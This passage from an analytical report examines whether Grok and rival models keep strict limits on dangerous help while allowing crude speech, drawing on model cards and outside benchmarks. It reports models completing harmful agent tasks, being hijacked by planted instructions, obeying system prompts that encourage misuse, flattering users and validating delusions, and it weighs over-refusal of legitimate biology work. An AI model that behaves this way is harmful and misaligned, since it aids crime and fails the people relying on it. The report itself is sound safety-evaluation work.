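A system prompt can set the two limits separately, as xAI's December 2025 prompt for Grok did, but it can't repair spillover already in the weights. A thorough policy also makes the prompt long and slow to process, and Pathmanathan and Huang point out that the model may miss the relevant instruction. Deliberative alignment, which trains the policy into the model, was partly a response to this problem.

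An input filter on a narrow topic is better suited to keeping one limit strict, because it does not screen for insults. xAI says in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) that it may now screen hacking requests as well as the topics its earlier filters covered.

Such filters allow crude speech because they cover only narrow topics, but they also miss dangerous requests outside those topics. A weapons filter won't stop a request for help with fraud or kidnapping, so stopping it depends on the model's own refusals. Even within its topic, a filter can miss a disguised request or block a legitimate one. The word filters that xAI added to Grok 4 in July 2025 seemed vulnerable to both errors.

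### Taking the knowledge out

Refusals and filters leave dangerous knowledge in the model. If a developer removes that knowledge from the training data, the model can't provide it from memory, even if later training to make it crude eliminates all its refusals.

The best controlled evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. One version of the filter deleted every document that matched a list of terms. A gentler version, used for the last stage of training, had a classifier check the matching documents and restore those that looked harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training, while the researchers note that several hundred steps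 or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards added after the main training.

Grok would benefit less from filtered training data because it can search the web, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds there. O'Brien and colleagues partly addressed this problem with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

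#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried removing data from a much larger model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it took cyberattack material out of the training data, because anyone would be able to download the model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

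| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without it | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model. That ranking fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, so the rest of the new training added much more skill than the removal took away.

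The effect was probably so modest for two reasons. First, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, so the base model may already have learned much of what Moonshot wanted to keep out. Second, hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that good with code can probably find many flaws without having read about attacks. Knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to isolate.

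Moonshot's test measures ability, which is separate from willingness. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that in official British and American tests of the earlier K3, the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. Removing data would not fix that, because K3.1 Pro could still attempt every hacking task anyone gave it and would just fail at more of them.

### What gets through several layers

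Developers usually combine these methods, and the result depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose that a model on its own answers 10% of dangerous requests, and that a filter misses 5%. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 50 get past the filter. The table shows how many of them might produce a dangerous answer:

| How the failures are related | Dangerous answers | Share of the 1,000 |
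|---|---|---|
| Independent: the model answers 10% of what the filter misses | 5 | 0.5% |
| Partly shared: it answers half of what the filter misses | 25 | 2.5% |
| Fully shared: the same disguised requests fool both | 50 | 5% |

Multiplying the layers' separate scores (10% × 5%) assumes that the layers are independent, which is probably too optimistic for disguised requests. A developer therefore needs to test the layers together on such requests.

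The same arithmetic shows how a filter can hide spillover. Suppose that training the model to be cruder doubles how often the model itself complies with harmful requests, from 10% to 20%. If the failures are independent, dangerous answers from the complete product rise from 5 to 10 per 1,000 requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the filter, they rise from 100 to 200, which is easy to detect. Even if the training made the model comply with every harmful request, the filter would keep the product's rate at 5%.

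A filter can keep blocking weapons requests even after training has weakened the model's own refusals, so a safe product does not show that loosening the speech limit left those refusals intact. xAI measured Grok 4.5's refusals of CBRN requests "with the full suite of safeguards enabled", which is the right way to assess the product but does not show how many requests the model would refuse on its own.

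Spillover matters even to someone who cares only about the product, because some versions may lack the filter. It could also affect every kind of dangerous help, while the filters cover only a few. A model that had become more willing to help with crime could keep an excellent score on chemical weapons and do much worse on fraud.

### What OpenAI and Nous Research tried

OpenAI planned to loosen its limits on erotica for adults, which depended on checking users' ages. By September 2026 it had repeatedly postponed the "adult mode" for ChatGPT and had no launch date, so the existing restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its rules for younger people. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that in August the company began moving users it identified as under 18 to a version that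 avoids romantic language.

On the hazardous side, OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry in 2025, as a precaution. The safe-completions study is OpenAI's most useful evidence here because it measured erotic and hateful content as well as biological risk, but the speech limits were still in force during those tests. Until OpenAI launches an adult mode and repeats the biology tests on it, its experience provides little evidence of whether it can loosen one limit and hold the other.

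Nous Research, an American developer of models with downloadable weights, went much further. It describes Hermes 4, released in August 2025, as "neutrally-aligned". On Nous's RefusalBench, which is not the biology benchmark of the same name, the largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 with reasoning on, ahead of Grok 4 at 51.3. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, refusals raise the score in only three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

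This scoring counts some refusals as correct but gives them very little weight. If the prompts were spread evenly across the categories, a model that answered every request would score about 91 out of 100, and one that refused every request would score about 9. Nous published no separate result for the three protected categories, so Hermes 4's score of 57.1 doesn't show whether the model refused those requests. Nous also didn't make weapons a protected category, so a model would gain points for answering any weapons request in the benchmark.

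The Hermes results also show that reasoning alone is not a safeguard. The same model scored only 43.2 with reasoning switched off, which suggests that it refused more often when it didn't reason first. Deliberative alignment uses reasoning to apply a safety policy, but reasoning can also lead a model to give an answer it should have withheld.

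## Have later Grok models kept the two limits apart?

Since August 2025, xAI has published refusal scores for Grok 4 Fast, 4.1, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6. In ordinary conversation, these models refused nearly all dangerous requests, but some did much worse when they could use software tools or when a system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI did not measure how crude the models' language was, so evidence about offensive speech has to come from other sources.

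### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.20

For its next few models, xAI mostly reused the tests it had introduced with Grok 4. In those tests, Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests in chat but carried out about one in seven harmful tasks as an agent. The table combines results from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the next two model cards. It shows how often each model did what it should have refused to do, except in the last row, which shows how often planted instructions hijacked it. Ranges cover different configurations, such as with and without reasoning.

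| Test | Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests in chat | 0%, English only | 5–7% | 0% |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 0–2% | 1–2% |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Harmful tasks for an agent (AgentHarm) | 8–10% | 4–14% | 30% |
| Hijacking by planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 0–3% | 1–5% | 33% |

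In the first row, only Grok 4.1 and 4.20 are comparable. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had run only the English requests on earlier models, although its test set covered six languages. The near-perfect chat scores for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast therefore cover only English. The jump to 5–7% may come from the other five languages rather than a weaker model, but xAI did not publish the separate English score for Grok 4.1 that would show which.

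Grok 4.1 seems safer under attack than without one, probably because of which requests xAI counts. The jailbreak test measures whether an attack makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, so it leaves out requests the model answers without an attack.

Grok 4.20 has the widest gap between its behavior in chat and its behavior as an agent. It answered almost no harmful requests in chat, but it carried out 30% of the AgentHarm tasks, which include fraud, cybercrime and harassment, without a jailbreak. That is about twice Grok 4's rate. xAI says only that the model refuses most such tasks and that the company will explore further safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

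Some of the rise may come from different test conditions. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast with a safety policy in its system prompt and Grok 4.1 with its production prompt, but it does not say which prompt it used for Grok 4.20. Even so, 30% is a poor result, and it would not have shown up in a chat test.

### Was Grok 4.1 a case of spillover?

In April 2026, xAI also published an automated audit of three models. xAI staff wrote short scenarios, and an auditing tool developed them into detailed situations that pressured the model to misbehave. The figures are the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaved.

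| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperated with misuse as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Cooperated when the system prompt encouraged misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Validated a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |

xAI had introduced Grok 4.1 as a model with "more natural, fluid dialogue", and it cooperated with misuse in a third of the chat scenarios, up from 19% for Grok 4. Spillover from a change in manner could look just like this. But a lot else differed between the models:

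- Natural conversation isn't crude conversation. xAI published nothing to show that Grok 4.1 was ruder than Grok 4.
- Grok 4.1 was much more sycophantic, meaning that it more readily agreed with a user who was wrong. Its rate on one test was 19–23%, against 7% for Grok 4 and 3–4% for Grok 4.20.
- xAI kept changing how it taught refusals. It relied heavily on a written policy in Grok 4's system prompt, trained Grok 4.1 on examples of good responses, and taught Grok 4.20 to reason about the policy.
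- The audit results don't specify whether Grok 4.1 had reasoning switched on. That can matter a great deal, because the reasoning version carried out 14% of the AgentHarm tasks and the other version 4%.
- xAI did not publish the number of scenarios. With 50 for each model, a gap between 19% and 33% could easily be chance. With 500, it could not.

Sycophancy seems the most promising explanation, since a chatbot that has learned to please people may go along with a fraudster for the same reason that it goes along with someone's delusion. In chat, cooperation with misuse rose and fell with both sycophancy and the validation of delusions, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. The explanation also fits Zhong and Li's experiment, in which a Llama model's refusals fell sharply when they pushed it towards a compliant persona.

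If that is what happened, Grok 4.1 is weak evidence of spillover from agreeableness rather than offensiveness, and a developer could cause the same problem while training a polite chatbot.

Grok 4.20 is further evidence against blaming misuse on permission for offensive speech. It cooperated with misuse in chat less often than Grok 4, yet its February 2026 system prompt still explicitly placed no restrictions on adult sexual or offensive content. xAI apparently reduced the misuse without withdrawing that permission. However, the audit may have used a different prompt, so it doesn't show how the model behaved when it was as crude as the February prompt allowed.

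#### Instructions that encourage misuse

Grok 4.20 was vulnerable to system prompts that encouraged misuse. xAI seems to have added such prompts to the agent scenarios. They made no difference to Grok 4's cooperation rate and slightly lowered Grok 4.1's, but they raised Grok 4.20's from 18% to 32%. xAI attributes the increase to Grok 4.20 being more obedient.

That obedience is awkward for xAI, which sets both limits partly through prompts. In September 2025, xAI partly addressed this by placing a safety policy ahead of any instructions from customers who built their own products on Grok 4 Fast, as it did in Grok's consumer prompts. Customers could add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but the model was supposed to ignore instructions that broke the policy. The 32% result suggests that Grok 4.20 would need that policy more than its predecessors did, unless the policy was already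 in place during the audit, in which case it wasn't strong enough.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI replaced most of its safety tests in July 2026. The general set for Grok 4.5 included requests with well-hidden harmful intent, whereas the old test had concentrated on clear intent. Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of the new requests and Grok 4.20 with almost none of the old ones, but this doesn't mean that Grok 4.5 was less safe, because its test was harder.

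The two newest models with model cards are easier to compare because xAI published their results side by side in August 2026. The table shows how often each one failed, with xAI's refusal rates for weapons requests converted into answer rates so that lower is better throughout.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Child sexual abuse material | 0.00% | 0.00% |
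| Dangerous biology requests | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear requests | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public test of harmful requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long attacks over many turns | no figure | 1.0% |
| Self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |

Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous item in xAI's biology and chemistry suites, but its failure rate on StrongREJECT more than doubled. These results can both be right because xAI has dedicated filters for biological and chemical weapons. On some products, the filters can stop requests that the model would have answered. StrongREJECT covers many more subjects, so its score probably depends more on the model's own refusals.

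How much the rise matters depends on which requests Grok fulfilled, and xAI published only the combined score. StrongREJECT includes hateful and sexual content as well as crime and violence. The extra failures might just reflect xAI's looser approach to speech if they were mostly obscene or hateful text, but if they were mostly practical help with crime, the hazardous-assistance limit had weakened.

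The rise could also be due to chance. If xAI used 300 requests, failures would have risen from about five to 12, which is weak evidence of a real change. If it used 3,000, they would have risen from about 45 to 117, which chance could hardly explain.

The improvement on standard jailbreaks is also somewhat uncertain because xAI continuously updates that set of attacks. The August figure for Grok 4.5 is identical to the one in its July card, so xAI may have copied the old result and tested Grok 4.6 on a newer set. A model fails the self-harm test if it gives dangerous help or if it refuses without directing the person to support. The rise from 0.50% to 0.84% could therefore reflect more refusals of that kind, with no increase in dangerous answers.

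#### Refusing legitimate biology

xAI's perfect biology and chemistry scores leave out over-refusal. Both suites contain benign questions, but xAI reports refusals only for the dangerous ones. The company mentions pairing harmful requests with benign ones to guard against over-refusal in Grok 4.5, but the only rate it gives is for hacking, where neither model refused any benign requests.

In another test, the most sensitive part of an internal biology benchmark, Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% of requests and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%. xAI describes these requests as "non-malicious" but potentially useful for biological weapons work. Refusing them may be sensible, but the stricter limit will also turn away some legitimate researchers.

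### A test with the hazard hidden

The best outside evidence on Grok 4.6 is in *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* by LatchBio, a biology software company. LatchBio's benchmark tests both whether a model refuses legitimate research and whether it assists with hazardous work. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the benchmark combines routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 hazardous ones that look like ordinary research. A filter that reacts to alarming words would block many of the routine tasks and miss the hazardous ones, so the model has to identify the purpose of each experiment.

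Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model LatchBio tested that scored above half on both. The benchmark combines the two rates with a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 × refusal rate × completion rate ÷ (refusal rate + completion rate)

For Grok 4.6 that gives 2 × 59.2 × 64.8 ÷ 124, or 61.9%. SpaceXAI reports an average of 62.1%, probably because of how the calculation weights repeated trials. The advantage of a harmonic mean over an ordinary average is clearer with two invented models alongside Grok:

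| Model | Hazardous tasks refused | Routine tasks completed | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Invented cautious model | 90% | 35% | 62.5% | 50.4% |
| Invented model that refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything. But it gives refusals and completed tasks equal weight. This matches SpaceXAI's view that the risk from over-refusal is "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". That view is hard to accept as a general rule in biology, because refusing a routine task usually delays a researcher's work, while completing a hazardous one could, in the worst case, contribute to many deaths.

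Grok 4.6 also failed to refuse roughly 19 of the 46 hazardous tasks. It may have got some of them wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often it succeeded at weapons work. Still, its refusal rate of about 60% is far below the 100% in xAI's own biology suite. The most likely reason is that xAI's requests were easier to recognise as dangerous.

The 59.2% is also imprecise because it comes from only 46 tasks. On a different sample of similar tasks, Grok's refusal rate could plausibly be between 45% and 73%.

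According to LatchBio, nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whereas the other models' refusals came overwhelmingly from separate moderation. Grok would help to neutralise a toxin, for example, but not to redesign one. Separate filtering can hide the loss of a model's own refusals, but Grok had little of it. Grok 4.6 therefore has a hazardous-assistance limit of its own, even if that limit sometimes fails. This makes it unlikely that xAI's permissive approach to speech had destroyed the model's refusals, but without a comparable model trained to be less permissive, it doesn't show whether they would otherwise have been stronger.

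LatchBio also found that the version xAI was serving by then did significantly better than the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested earlier. Two tests of "Grok 4.6" may therefore involve different models, so xAI's August scores don't necessarily apply to the model LatchBio praised.

### How do other developers' models compare?

Other companies' models provide a rough control. If tolerance for offensive speech made a model much readier to give dangerous help, Grok should do worse than rivals from more cautious companies. It did in 2025, when Grok 4 scored below models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on Stanford's safety tests. By August 2026 the order had reversed on at least two tests, LatchBio's and HackerBench, xAI's own hacking benchmark. xAI ran every model on HackerBench with its developer's standard safeguards:

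| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests it complied with | Benign requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

xAI decided which requests a model should refuse, and it uses the benchmark to adjust its own safeguards, so Grok has a home advantage. Many dual-use hacking requests come from people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI or Anthropic may have chosen to allow some that xAI counts as failures. These results are poor evidence that Grok is safer than its rivals. They do make it harder to argue that Grok is unusually willing to help hackers.

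Determined users can get hazardous help from politer chatbots too. In the US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all resisted at first but later gave usable information for an attack.

A better control would score the same models on both controversial speech and dangerous help, but very few published results do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* comes closest. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was loose on defamation but strict on violent crime. However, defamation is a small part of what xAI permits, and one model isn't enough to show whether the two limits usually change together.

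xAI could fill much of this gap with data it probably has. Its general set of harmful requests covers all the major categories in its policy, but it publishes one score for the lot. Separate rates for harassment, fraud and weapons would show whether Grok's failures cluster on the speech side.

### Did the speech side stay loose?

A strict weapons limit is evidence that xAI has kept the two limits apart only if Grok's speech limits are still loose. If xAI had made Grok more polite while improving its refusals, the good scores would show only that Grok had become more cautious overall.

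The closest xAI's model cards come to testing speech is a measure of political bias. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI asked paired questions about political topics and had another model compare the answers, scoring each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias. The average was 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. Both are closer to significant bias than to some bias, which is a bad result for a company that promises a truth-seeking model.

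xAI then measured bias only now and then. It had already left the test out for a coding model, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), where it had an obvious excuse. It also left it out for Grok 4.1 and 4.20, which it released to the public as chatbots. A different test appeared with Grok 4.5, which had a bias rate of 20.4%. That test also counts opinions where the model should have stayed neutral, so the figure doesn't show an improvement on 0.79. The Grok 4.6 card has no bias result.

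Even a complete series would not show how offensive Grok is, because a courteous answer about taxation can be more politically slanted than an obscene joke that insults both parties equally. To show that, xAI would need to report how often Grok refuses crude requests that its policy allows and how crude its answers are.

Without those figures, the best evidence is what xAI offered and what outsiders found. Grok's prompt still permitted offensive content in February 2026. A month earlier, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, had tested Grok's app, website and X account. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised Grok's content moderation and age checks. This supports the view that the consumer product was still permissive, but the rating also reflects broader safety failures, so it isn't a measure of rude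 speech.

SpaceX listed Grok's "spicy" mode as a risk to investors when it prepared to go public in 2026. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, the company warned that such modes could be harsher and more irreverent than its standard products. SpaceX would have had little reason to warn about a mode it had abandoned, although companies also list remote risks in their disclosures to investors.

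Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are harder to judge because xAI launched them for coding and office work. Customers could use them through programming tools, Microsoft Office add-ins and xAI's API. xAI planned to bring Grok 4.6 to its website, mobile apps and X "at a later date". At launch, then, the rude jokes on X came from a different model than the one with the best weapons scores. That model's refusals might hold up when it is prompted to be outrageous, but xAI's published results don't cover that combination.

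Grok 4.20 is the better example. By the time of its April 2026 model card, the public could use it in Grok's consumer apps, its most recent known prompt lifted most restrictions on offensive content, and it answered almost no plainly harmful requests in chat. If xAI was still using that prompt, the product combined loose speech limits with a strict hazardous-assistance limit, at least in conversations where the criminal intent was clear. It scored 30% on AgentHarm, so its hazardous-assistance limit can't be called strict when it acts as an agent.

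Grok 4.6's scores may not carry over to later models. Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026 with safety improvements, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), but xAI does not appear to have published a model card for it. Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, when Musk said the team had extensively revised the model's fine-tuning data (*Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, EconoTimes, 2026). Such a revision could weaken refusals even if the new data is polite.
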